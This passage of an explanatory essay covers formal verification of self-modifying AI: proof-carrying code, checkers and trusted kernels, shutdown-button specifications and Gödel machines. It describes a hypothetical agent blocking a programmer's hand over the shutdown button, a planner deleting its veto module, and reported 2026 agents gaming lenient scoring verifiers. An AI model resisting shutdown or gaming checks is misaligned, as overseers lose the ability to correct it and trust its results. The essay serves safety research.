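The corollary's conclusion is true for some other rewriting rules. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and each rewrite shifts the answers by one place, so that the successor does on input 0 what the old program did on input 1. Even if you know that a program returns 0 on input 0, you may have no way of telling whether it returns anything on input 1. Dynamic safety is undecidable here because a question about the successor is just a question about the old program's behavior on another input, which Rice's theorem already covers.

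According to the same corollary, lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. But undecidability only rules out an algorithm that gets every case right. If each rewrite of a chess program adds one opening to its repertoire and provably leaves its shutdown routine unchanged, a short induction proves that the routine survives every rewrite, though the program never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply once designers limit the rewrites to a small, fixed set, but adds that the system then loses some capacity to improve itself. The preprint's theorems don't establish how much it loses, which is an engineering question.

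The preprint has two further results, one about weaker checks and one about supervision by other AIs. Any verifier that only looks at a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs will pass some system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is true of testing, but the preprint extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, overlooking verifiers that read the code. The proof about `divide` is finite, and it covers every input. The result on supervision assumes that each supervising AI is general and modifies itself, and so needs its own supervisor, without end. A proof checker of a few hundred lines that never changes doesn't fit that assumption, even if it supervises a far cleverer system.

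### From the code to the world

Even a valid proof about a rewrite is only about the program, whereas designers mostly care about what happens outside it. In the 2013 conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky said that first-order logic, the standard language of formal proofs, is a poor fit for the environment. It suits transistors much better, and he noted that people increasingly use proofs for them and rely less on statistical testing. Engineers design a transistor to be either on or off and have the chip's complete wiring plan, but nobody has such a plan for an environment like a street.

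Yudkowsky therefore wanted to prove theorems about the AI's reasoning and treat the environment probabilistically. An AI's estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow may be rough, but the rule for revising it when clouds appear can be exact, and one can try to prove that the AI follows that rule. The ideal rule, Bayesian updating, takes too much computation to follow in full. Yudkowsky doubted that one could prove even that an AI approximates it, so he settled for a weaker proof that the AI can expect each change to improve its reasoning.

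A proof about a program doesn't establish that the program's inputs are accurate. Engineers might prove that a driverless car's program brakes whenever the estimated distance to an obstacle falls below ten metres. If the vision system misclassifies a white lorry as sky, the estimate stays at fifty metres and the car doesn't brake, even though the theorem is true.

Engineers can reduce the number of assumptions a proof relies on by making it cover more of the system. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) recommends proving theorems about real, runnable code instead of a simplified model, ideally including the operating system and the hardware. A proof that includes the operating system no longer has to assume that it works as documented, but still assumes that the physical chip matches its design. The proof itself may also contain an error. Gwern's *The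 Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that mathematical proofs are unreliable in practice and that this limits how confident anyone can be in their conclusions. Checking a proof by machine removes many of these errors, but not mistakes in the assumptions.

*Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), a research outline for the British funding agency ARIA, proposes a more ambitious plan, which is to combine mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. The outline states the belief that people will eventually be able to build auditable models that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. One could then prove that an action has good effects in such a model. Whether it has them in the world would depend on the model's accuracy, so Yudkowsky's difficulty would remain, but people could at least inspect and criticise the model.

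*Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so designers must also build safety into the physical, digital and social infrastructure that the AI interacts with. For example, a lock that provably opens only for a valid key has a much shorter specification than an AI that never misuses what is behind the door.

### The shutdown button

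Steinhardt's wrapper, which stops any algorithm once an input becomes 1, need not slow the algorithm down by more than a factor of two. In Python it could look like this:

```
def run(state):
    while button() == 0:
        for _ in range(1000):
            state = step(state)
```

The function `step` carries out one step of the algorithm, and `button` reads the input. The specification is that once the input becomes 1 and stays there, the algorithm performs at most 1,000 more steps. This holds because the program runs exactly 1,000 steps between readings, so the next reading comes at most 1,000 steps after the input changes, and that reading ends the loop. The proof assumes that every step finishes and that no step can alter the wrapper. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds whatever `step` computes, whether the algorithm is a chess program or a superintelligence.

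Now let the algorithm be Yudkowsky's agent that stacks red blocks. Suppose it expects to stack 100 blocks if it carries on and 10 if someone switches it off now, and that holding a hand over the button takes as long as stacking one block. It sees a programmer reaching for the button. It expects 99 blocks if it stops her and 10 if it lets her press the button, so it stops her. The input stays 0, and the wrapper still meets its specification, because the theorem covers only what happens after the input becomes 1.

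Steinhardt had deliberately left this out. In his version the input arrives from outside, because he thought one first had to explain how an AI can reason sensibly about an environment that contains it. Yudkowsky was willing to start with an intermediate case, in which the signal is a light in the sky that the agent can't affect. The agent can still rewrite itself to ignore the light, and the task is to design one that keeps responding. Steinhardt's idea was a constraint that the agent must always obey the signal. Yudkowsky called this a very preliminary engagement with the problem, since such an agent would still block a hand that it could see.

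A natural response is to strengthen the specification, but every stronger version has a problem of its own.

| Requirement | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| This program stops within 1,000 steps of the input becoming 1 | The agent builds a second machine without the wrapper |
| The agent and everything it builds stop when the input becomes 1 | The agent puts a hand over the button |
| The agent never does anything that makes a press less likely | The agent may not shield the button from a stray laser, or even work well, because satisfied operators have less reason to press it |

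Yudkowsky ultimately wanted an AI that protects itself from a meteorite but not from a programmer. That is easy to say in English, but to prove that a program has this property, someone has to define the difference in terms the proof can use.

He also mentioned including the button in the agent's utility function to give it a reason to accept shutdown. In the example, suppose the agent receives a bonus, measured in blocks, when the button stops it. If the bonus is below 89, being switched off is worth less than 99 blocks, and the agent still blocks the programmer's hand. If the bonus is above 90, being switched off is worth more than the 100 blocks the agent could otherwise stack, so it presses the button itself. Only a bonus between 89 and 90 has the intended effect, and these limits move whenever the agent revises its forecast. An engineer could prove that the program gives a bonus of exactly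 89.5, and the agent could still resist shutdown the next day.

Steinhardt objected to the set-up because it assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which he considered a bad framework for AI. Yudkowsky answered that the assumption was mainstream and invited him to show how an agent built on another framework would leave the button alone. If Steinhardt was right, the numbers above apply to a kind of system that nobody will build, but a specification written for another kind could still omit the programmer's hand.

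A proof guarantees only what its specification states, so designers must check the specification instead of the program. For `divide`, this is much easier, because the specification fits on one line and anyone who has learned division can see that it is right. For "let people switch you off", the specification is the hard part. Gaps in it also matter more when the program is an agent that searches for the best permitted action. Unlike `divide`, the block-stacking agent compares all the actions open to it, and it chooses to put the hand over the button because that scores highest.

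Cryptographers have met the same difficulty with real proofs. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) recalls that Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only if she could factor a large number. Since factoring large numbers is hard, people called the system "provably secure", a phrase that MIRI warns can be misleading. The proof covers an attacker who only intercepts messages, but one who can get the owner's machine to decrypt a message of her choice can break the system easily.

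A small example with n = 77 shows how the attack works. To encrypt a number, the system squares it and keeps the remainder after division by 77. The attacker encrypts 10, which gives 23, and asks the machine to decrypt 23. It may well return 32, because 32² also leaves remainder 23. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the attacker has the secret factors 7 and 11. Rabin's theorem is correct, and the attack uses the idea behind its proof, that anyone who can decrypt can also factor.

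Cryptographers who find a gap in a specification can publish a better system and ask people to switch. This may be harder with a self-modifying AI. If it accepts only rewrites that provably meet its specification, every successor inherits that specification and any gap in it, even though each proof is valid.

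## Accepting only changes that fit a checkable formalism

A designer who has settled on a specification still has to enforce it on every rewrite. The most direct way is to let the system propose anything but install only what a fixed procedure can verify. This applies the suggester-verifier architecture to the system's own code, and every round follows the same steps:

1. The system writes new code, together with evidence that the code meets the specification. The evidence can be a full formal proof or only the part that is hard to find, such as an invariant.
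2. A checker that the system cannot edit tests the evidence against the exact text of the new code.
3. If the evidence holds, the checker installs that text. If it fails, or if the checker reaches its time limit, the old code keeps running.

The checker has to install the new program itself, because otherwise the system could submit evidence about one program and then run another. It also needs a time limit, because some evidence could take forever to check. If the checker rejects a change when time runs out, the system loses at most one improvement, which it can submit again with better evidence.

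### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this arrangement for operating systems, which sometimes have to run small programs supplied by users, such as filters that pick certain packets out of network traffic. A faulty filter running with the operating system's privileges could read or overwrite anything in memory. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that whoever supplies the filter should attach a proof that it is safe, and they called the combination proof-carrying code.

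The operating system first publishes a safety policy, for instance that a filter may read only the packet it is examining. When a filter arrives, the operating system derives from its instructions a logical statement whose truth guarantees that the filter obeys the policy. Then it checks that the attached proof proves this statement. Suppose every packet is at least 64 bytes long, numbered from 0. For a filter that reads byte 12, the statement is 12 < 64, which takes one line to prove. If the filter reads byte i, where i is a number it found in the packet, the statement is i < 64. This can't be proved, because a sender could have written 5,000 there. The supplier has to add an instruction that skips the read unless i < 64, and then the filter can be proved safe.

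Because the operating system derives the statement from the code it received, it doesn't have to trust the supplier. If an attacker alters the filter in transit, either the proof no longer fits or the altered filter still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried this with several hand-written filters. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed with no further checks.

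A self-modifying AI writes its own replacements, whereas a packet filter does not affect which filter the operating system runs next. The policy for packet filters was also easy to state because it concerned only memory. A specification about what happens in the world needs a model of the world, which may have infinitely many states.

### Steinhardt's finite regions

Steinhardt's 2013 proposal deals with the infinitely many states. His program runs in a loop:

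```
while True:
    action = chooseAction(world_state)
    world_state = propagateWorldState(world_state, action)
    utility = calculateUtility(world_state)
```

A self-modification replaces `chooseAction` with a new function, `chooseAction2`. Steinhardt suggested dividing the world states into finitely many regions and drawing an arrow from one region to another whenever some state in the first leads to some state in the second. The arrows cover every move the program can make, but they over-approximate its behaviour because a path along them may join moves that no single run would combine. Since the diagram is finite, a simple search can always determine which regions a path from the current one can reach.

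For example, a warehouse robot's world state could be its battery charge, any number from 0 to 100. A small task uses 30 points, a large task uses 50, and recharging restores the charge to 100. The motors fail below 10 points, and the specification is that the charge never falls that low. Four regions are enough to start with: Full (90 to 100), Half (50 up to 90), Low (10 up to 50) and Flat (below 10). The charge is now 100. The robot's current `chooseAction` does a small task when the charge is in Full and recharges otherwise, so the robot completes one small task per charge.

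The robot first proposes a function that also does small tasks in Half. A small task started in Full leaves between 60 and 70 points, which is in Half. One started in Half leaves at least 20 and less than 60, which is in Half or Low. In Low the robot recharges and returns to Full. No arrow from these regions leads to Flat, so the checker accepts the change. The charge now goes from 100 to 70 to 40 and back to 100, and the robot completes two small tasks per charge.

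Next it proposes to do a large task in Half instead of a small one. From Half, a large task leaves from 0 up to 40 points, so there are arrows to both Low and Flat. The checker finds the path Full, Half, Flat and rejects the proposal. This is a false alarm, because the real robot would go from 100 to 70 to 20 and then recharge. A large task is dangerous only if the charge is below 60, and the robot would never start one there. The diagram doesn't capture this because it puts charges of 55 and 70 in the same region.

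The robot can submit the same code again with a finer division that cuts Half in two at 60:

| Region | Action | Charge afterwards | Arrow to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (90 to 100) | small task | 60 to 70 | Upper half |
| Upper half (60 up to 90) | large task | 10 up to 40 | Low |
| Lower half (50 up to 60) | large task | 0 up to 10 | Flat |
| Low (10 up to 50) | recharge | 100 | Full |

The arrow to Flat is still there, but it starts from Lower half, and no arrow leads into Lower half. A robot that starts in Full can therefore never reach Lower half or Flat, so the checker accepts the change. "The charge is in Full, Upper half or Low" is an invariant of the new program. Someone or something had to find that 60 was the right place to cut, but the checker only has to recalculate four rows.

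Steinhardt's own condition was more demanding than staying out of a bad region. He wanted a number N such that

utility2(n) > utility(n) for all n > N,

where utility2 is the utility that the new function yields. Whether the robot's first proposal passes depends on how the designer defines utility. Suppose it is 1 in any step in which the robot completes a small task and 0 in any step in which it recharges. The old function yields 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the new one yields 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. In steps 3, 9, 15 and every sixth step after that, the new robot recharges while the old one would have been working. The condition fails, and the checker has to refuse a change that raises output from one task every two steps to two every three. If utility is the total number of tasks completed so far, the new function is ahead from the fourth step onwards and the condition holds.

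Steinhardt conceded that a division into finite regions could be called a fairly weak proof system, but he said verification engineers had used such techniques with great success on fairly complex systems. If those techniques weren't enough, he said, the checker could accept any formal proof of safety instead.

### A robot that vets its own rewrites

A commenter in the same online discussion imagined a robot that uses one safety check for both its movements and changes to its own code. The robot has an arm in a box with cooking tools, cake ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A planning module proposes actions, and a veto module blocks any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. It also blocks any plan whose effects it can't predict, so the robot may not throw a spoon at the wall. The commenter assumed that the veto module, the operating system and the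 hardware are free of bugs. The robot's cakes aren't very good, so the builders let the planning module edit a copy of the robot's code and switch to it, subject to the same veto.

Suppose the planning module proposes replacing bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, with merge sort, which sorts two halves separately and then merges them. For 1,000 numbers, bubble sort needs up to about 500,000 comparisons and merge sort about 10,000. Both return the same list, so the rest of the program doesn't need to change. A veto module can approve the change if it can verify this argument and also check that merge sort, which needs extra memory, won't run out of it while the arm is moving.

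Another commenter expected the robot to be safe but unable to improve itself much, because nobody had designed its veto module for self-modification. If the module can only simulate the arm, it can't predict what a new program will do with the arm, so it blocks every rewrite, including merge sort. More dangerously, a veto module that checks only the next movement would let the planning module delete it, because editing a file doesn't press the button.

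A veto module that understands code needs a policy on its own replacement. It should block any rewrite that removes or bypasses it, since later plans would then go unchecked. It can approve a faster version of itself if there is a proof that both versions give the same verdict on every plan, much like the proof required for merge sort. But the faster version would still block the same plans, so if the cakes are poor because the module blocks too many, the robot needs a module that approves some of them.

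Suppose a new veto module can predict how a spoon will bounce, and so approves some throws. The old module can't check these approvals one by one, because it can't predict a bouncing spoon. It could accept the new module only on the basis of a general argument, for example that the new module approves a plan only after proving it safe. Without such an argument, it has to reject the new module, and the robot never gets better at judging what is safe. A designer may want this limit, in which case she can put the veto module outside the code that the robot may edit, and replace it herself when she has a better one.

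### What the designer has to understand

The designer has to understand the specification, the axioms and the checker. For the warehouse robot, the axioms include how much charge each action uses. If the battery ages and a small task starts using 42 points, the charge falls from 100 to 58, and the large task then takes it to 8. The motors fail even though the checker worked correctly. The designer also relies on the compiler and the hardware to run the program that was checked.

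As with any suggester, she can ignore how the system found its proposal, and the checker can verify the proof for her. She needs to understand the new code only if she cares about something the specification leaves out.

Ignoring the source of a proposal makes mistakes in the specification and the checker more serious. A well-meaning programmer will rarely happen on a rewrite that exploits an error in the checker, but a system that tries thousands of rewrites and keeps whatever passes is much more likely to find one, even if no part of it aims to deceive.

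### What the restriction excludes

A system loses little by refusing safe but contrived programs, like the one in the proof of Rice's theorem. The greater worry is that a weak formalism might exclude the changes that would help most.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of variables. The warehouse robot has only one variable, but a robot with ten variables, each divided into ten ranges, has ten billion regions. The method also requires someone to work out where each region leads, and nobody can do that for a large language model that serves as `chooseAction`. The only safe over-approximation would assume that the model might choose any action in any region. That would include large tasks at any charge, so there would be an arrow from Low to Flat, and the checker would reject every new version of the model, good or bad.

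A common way around this is to put a small readable program between the model and the motors. In the warehouse robot, this program could order a recharge whenever the model's chosen action would leave the battery with less than 10 points. The battery then never runs flat, whichever model the robot uses, and engineers can replace the model without a new proof. But the proof doesn't cover whether the model chooses sensible tasks. The restriction allows changes to the weights only when the specification is weak enough that no weights can violate it.

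Fallenstein replied to Steinhardt that an AI will also need assurance about distant successors whose code nobody has written yet, and that a method for analysing particular programs doesn't provide it.

Even where a proof is possible, someone has to write it, and language models increasingly do that work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested how often off-the-shelf models could write code with a proof that a checker accepted. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find much of a proof automatically, while Lean requires the user to supply more of it. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These figures date from September 2025, so newer models probably do better.

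In those tests the models started from a finished specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models could write specifications in Lean from plain-English descriptions. The best model got just over half of the specifications right and completed fewer than 5% of the proofs at the first attempt.

A wrong specification can do more harm than a failed proof attempt. When a model fails to find a proof, the checker refuses the change, and the system loses some computing time and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one proof 96% of the time, though in practice attempts at hard problems tend to fail repeatedly. When a model writes a wrong specification, the checker may approve code that does the wrong thing, and further attempts don't reveal the mistake. Letting a system write its own specifications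 therefore removes much of the protection, unless people read them.

### Trusted kernels in 2026

A self-modifying system's trusted kernel is the part that decides which changes to accept and that the system is not allowed to change. Some experimental systems from 2026 have one, but it checks less than Steinhardt had in mind.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes mathematical proofs in Lean and rewrites its own prompts, tools and working procedure from one generation to the next. A small fixed program around the agent has Lean recheck every submitted proof, whether or not the agent reports success. The program rejects proofs that contain `sorry` or `admit`, which let a Lean user leave gaps in a proof, and proofs that introduce new top-level commands, which the agent could use to prove an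 easier theorem than the one it was set. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files, and the fixed program blocks or reverts any tampering with the program's own files.

The initial agent makes one attempt at a proof and has no procedure for repairing it. It solved 12.7% of 244 test problems that played no part in the agents' development. After 15 generations, the best agent that Li and colleagues tested solved 45.1%. In that run, the practice problems became harder as the agents improved. With a fixed set, the best agent solved 32.0%.

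This system uses Lean to verify theorems, but it does not verify rewrites of the agent. A rewritten agent only has to pass basic tests that it runs and returns answers in the right form. Its score then determines how often later versions are built from it. One ninth-generation agent solved only 11.9% of the test problems, fewer than the initial agent. So a bad rewrite can make the agent worse at finding proofs, but it shouldn't be able to get a false theorem counted as proved. This guarantee is useful as long as people want only proofs from the agent.

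Most tasks don't have a checker as dependable as Lean. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent for problems whose answers a program can check. The agent can't write to the kernel, which holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data and the spending limits. It may edit everything else about itself, including its prompts, tools, skills and notes.

Ganesan wrote most of the verifiers that score solutions, and two of them remained exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed. The agents that propose solutions gamed lenient scoring rules four times. In one task, the goal was to find the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. Within two and a half minutes, the agents had cut the counted parameters to one by moving four of the network's five weights into the surrounding program as constants. In another task, the agents searched telescope data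 for unknown planets. The scoring didn't cap submissions of objects that pass in front of their star only once or twice, and one agent exploited this by submitting 240 single events and 39 double ones.

The verifiers ran as written and no agent broke into the kernel, but the scoring rules didn't express what Ganesan wanted. Agents later wrote the verifiers themselves in three fully autonomous runs, and in one of these the verifier gave worse solutions higher scores. The system had tested the verifier on known cases, had another agent attack it, and had a third check the final answer independently. These checks all missed the mistake because they tested whether the verifier accepted the right solutions, not whether it ranked them correctly. In two of the four gaming incidents, the agents had openly described the exploit in their notes, so reading the notes would have been an easy way to catch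 it.

A separate gate in the kernel evaluates the agent's edits to itself. An edit may change at most 12 files, and none that belong to the kernel. It must not noticeably lower the agent's scores on two sets of tasks, and the edited agent may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run. If the scores rise suspiciously far, a person must review the edit before it can be accepted. The gate measures performance and doesn't check proofs, so it can't establish anything about tasks outside the tests. Ganesan reports only one edit that the gate evaluated, which consisted of four pieces of advice the system had drawn from its own earlier runs. The advice raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, so the gate rejected it. Because that rejection was based on cost, it gives no evidence of how well the gate would catch a harmful edit.

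### Whether some part has to stay fixed

Both systems keep their kernel out of the agent's reach. It is less clear whether a self-modifying system needs a permanently fixed part at all. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that modification is always the action of one thing on another, so the part that does the modifying must stay unmodified "at least for the duration of change". In Perrier's algebra, U stands for the update and Π picks out the feature by which one recognises the system as the same one. The feature is stable if

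UΠ = ΠU,

meaning that it makes no difference whether one applies Π before or after the update. A system that may also rewrite the tests by which it identifies its own features has no guarantee that such a Π exists.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) seems to contradict this. It defines a class of programs that simulate their own code, evaluate the result and output a modified successor. Its theorem states that no part of such a program's working code, including the part that does the rewriting, is structurally immune to being rewritten.

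Perrier's qualification about "the duration of change" makes the two claims compatible. According to Zhang and colleagues, a program can replace the part that does the rewriting in three steps, none of which changes that part while it is running. Applied to the cake-making robot, the steps would be as follows:

1. The robot stores the code of a new veto module as ordinary data, while the old module stays in charge.
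2. It changes the setting that determines which module to consult, so that the new one takes over.
3. It overwrites the old module, which nothing uses any more.

The robot has a working veto module throughout, but by the end nothing of the original is left. The procedure guarantees that the robot always has some veto module, but not that the new one still protects the puppy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety rule in the program's own source can never be a hard constraint, because the program might first rewrite the evaluator that protects the rule and then the rule itself. In their view, unconditional protection requires a boundary outside the program, in hardware, a surrounding program or an institution, where the system has no write access.

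The theorem does not fully support this conclusion. The preprint defines a program's successor as whatever its stored rules produce from its current code, so a given program has only one possible next version. The proof reaches every possible text only by substituting other rules, including an evaluator that accepts everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter evaluator limits which paths a system actually takes. If the cake robot's veto module rejects every edit to itself, and the robot has no bugs and no other way of changing its code, a designer could prove by induction that the module survives every rewrite. The case for an outside boundary is practical, because real programs have bugs, and a bug elsewhere in the code could compromise a rule inside the program.

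People can still improve a kernel that the system can't change. Ganesan did so repeatedly, fixing bugs and, on three occasions, writing new sets of search strategies by hand. In the first session with the new strategies for mathematics, the system found one of its best results. Every discovery Ganesan reports came from the agent's original prompts and tools, and by Ganesan's account the changes made by hand mattered most. Under this arrangement a person decides which changes are acceptable, but the standard for accepting them improves only as fast as people can improve it.

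## General proofs about successors no one can predict

Instead of using a fixed kernel, designers could let the system change any part of itself, including the part that judges changes, provided it first proves that the change serves its goal. The proof may use any argument that a rich formal system can express, whereas Steinhardt's finite regions allow only one kind of argument.

### The Gödel machine

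The Gödel machine is the most fully worked-out design of this kind. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer with a lifetime of T steps and an initial program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing method of learning from rewards, which Schmidhuber assumes can be improved. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites of the program that it can prove useful. The two parts run side by side, and a rewrite may replace either or both.

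At each moment the machine's goal is to maximise its utility, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E stands for the expected value, given the current state of the machine and its environment. Schmidhuber allows any other goal that someone can write as a formula, such as the reward in the worst case.

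The programmers supply the axioms from which all proofs start. These cover:

- the hardware, for example that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps;
- rewards and costs, for example that a certain input is worth 3 points;
- the environment, which may be as little as the assumption that inputs follow some unknown but computable probability distribution;
- the text of the initial program;
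- the utility function;
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

The initial program contains these axioms, so it has to contain a description of itself, which the quine trick makes possible.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs from a small set of instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies an inference rule to two earlier lines. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow, so every finished proof is valid. Another instruction records the contents of part of the machine's memory as a theorem, so the machine can use its observations in proofs. Memory can change during the reading, so the theorem states which time step it describes. For example, a reading that starts at step 7,770,000 might yield a theorem about the contents at step 7,775,555.

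### Switching now or searching on

Once a proof technique has written a candidate rewrite, it tries to prove the target theorem:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

If it succeeds and time t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and then hands control to the rewrite, which may overwrite all of the software. "Do not switch" means continuing to run the old program, including its search for other rewrites.

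Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 points per step but delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching for another 100 steps, it would find a program that earns 3 points per step. Switching now yields 2,000 points, and waiting yields 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, so the target theorem is false. A rewrite that earned 2 points per step and kept the searcher would yield 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900, so the machine should switch. If the better program were 600 steps away, waiting would yield only 600 × 1 + 400 × 3 = 1,800, and the machine should switch even to the rewrite that deletes the searcher.

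Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. For any formalisable utility function, if the formal system is consistent, each rewrite the machine carries out has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The utility of waiting already accounts for every rewrite the searcher might produce later, so if one of them were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false. "Global" is relative to the machine's own axioms, utility function and searcher, so the theorem doesn't imply that the machine finds the best of all possible programs.

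Consistency is also too weak an assumption to support the conclusion. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite, but it can still prove falsehoods, as the warehouse robot's system would once its battery had aged. A proof guarantees that the rewrite is better only if the axioms are true. Schmidhuber recognises that real hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic version would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability.

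### What the machine protects

A Gödel machine may rewrite its own utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the current one. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about errors that nothing corrects. A rewrite that altered a tenth of what the machine values would normally score worse by the old values, so the machine would not make it. The machine also does not need a new guarantee for every later change, because the proof for the first rewrite must account for everything that follows from it, including the further rewrites it makes possible.

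This protects the present utility function together with any gaps in it. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine makes any change it can prove does not lower expected utility. If a shutdown routine has no effect on expected utility, the machine could delete it under the relaxed rule without gaining anything, while the strict rule would require some gain, such as a little free memory.

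The proof searcher has no special protection either. Schmidhuber expects that the machine may delete it, along with most of its other software, in an environment where the best policy is to press the same lever forever, as quickly as possible. The designer can count on each change being worthwhile by the standard the machine used when it made the change, but not on any part of the original program surviving.

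### Why the proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems should be easy to prove, because a proof only has to establish which of two utilities is larger, without calculating either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should set off now without working out the best route.

Most useful rewrites are less obvious, so finding a proof requires a search. Schmidhuber's proposed searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their length. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets a share of 16^−20, or about 1 in 10^24. If that technique needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the searcher will spend about 10^27 steps across all techniques before it finishes. At a billion steps per second, that takes tens of billions of years.

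Schmidhuber proves that the search is optimal in that this delay is a constant factor, which doesn't grow as the problems get harder. But a machine with a finite life can't ignore the constant. He expects the machine to reduce it by rewriting the searcher, but the searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed. He ends the paper by asking which theorems the programmers should supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. A language model might now be a better source of proofs than enumeration, and the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher.

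A better searcher would still have difficulty proving the target theorem, that switching beats waiting. The proof requires an upper limit on how good the outcome of waiting could be. Fallenstein and Soares explain that a Gödel machine can't establish this limit because it can't prove that its own formal system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a machine that relied on one might approve any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine can't rule out that waiting will bring this luck, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better. Waiting means continuing to run as a Gödel machine, which is harder to evaluate than the default in the suggester-verifier architecture, which can be as simple as doing nothing.

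This affects even an example that Schmidhuber considers easy, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Faster searching helps only if it leads to good rewrites. To establish that it will, the machine has to trust its own future proofs, and the Löbian obstacle stands in the way of that trust.

Schmidhuber responds to worries about unprovable improvements by arguing that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, people can't do much either. But people often adopt changes that they can't prove useful, because the changes did well in tests. His earlier success-story algorithm worked this way, keeping a self-modification only if the system had gained reward faster since making it, and undoing the others. He regards the Gödel machine as far more powerful in theory, but the older method solved a complex task in practice.

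### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was working on an implementation when Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and internal state. Sleight divides computation into tiny blocks and lets a program interrupt itself between any two of them, which gives it about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A program can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the layer that runs it.

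Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still encoding the rules by which the system executes programs, so that a program inside it could reason about them, and he mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work here. They normally reason about something static, but here they would have to reason about a running program with limited time and memory that contained the theorem prover itself.

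He wasn't optimistic that anyone could start a Gödel machine, sit back and wait for a superintelligence. He thought a growing AI might need a lot of interaction with people, who would test it from time to time, as schools test children, and correct it where necessary. So he was also working on a different architecture that followed this approach.

Some later systems use the Gödel machine name but do not rely on proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes based on test results. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which also improves the evaluator that scores its agents. The system keeps the evaluator fixed during each phase and replaces it only with one that does better on trusted examples.

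In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the Harvard computer scientist Nada Amin (2026) presents a small system in which proofs decide which changes are allowed. The system is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, and each level can change how the level below it works. A gate between levels admits a change only with a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the original, which means roughly that it adds new behaviour without altering the old. In the system's language, (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2", so (2 3 4) would normally be an error because 2 is not a function. The gate admits a change that gives such expressions a meaning, so that (2 3 4) yields 24 while (+ 1 2) still yields 3. It refuses a change that doubles every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

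This falls between the two options. The proofs can use all of Lean's logic, but they establish a narrow property and don't show whether a change is useful. The gate at one level can be changed through the gate one level up. The program that checks Lean proofs never changes, so the system still has a trusted kernel.

### The millionth successor

In 2013, Fallenstein and Steinhardt argued about why anyone would need proofs more general than those program verifiers already use. Steinhardt had dismissed as naive the reasoning that a rewrite is safe because the rewritten system will only do things it has proved safe. He thought a proof of safety required analyzing the program in question.

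Fallenstein replied that Steinhardt seemed to be relying on the same reasoning. Steinhardt expected his proposed AI to be safe because it would accept only changes that came with a proof of safety, even though he had not seen any of those changes. Fallenstein considered this reasoning perfectly good and wanted the AI to be able to use it too.

Imagine that the programmers build AI 1, which builds AI 2, and so on to AI 1,000,000. The argument for the safety of the whole chain runs as follows:

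1. The programmers establish that AI 1 is safe.
2. Building an unsafe AI is an unsafe act, so a safe AI builds only safe ones.
3. Therefore AI 2 is safe, which makes AI 3 safe, and so on down the chain.

The argument contains no details of how AI 1,000,000 works. Its designer, AI 999,999, is much smarter than the programmers and uses principles that neither they nor AI 1 understand. Yet before AI 1 builds AI 2, it has to be confident about everything AI 2 will do, including building AI 3. So AI 1 has to reason about distant successors in the same general way as the programmers do.

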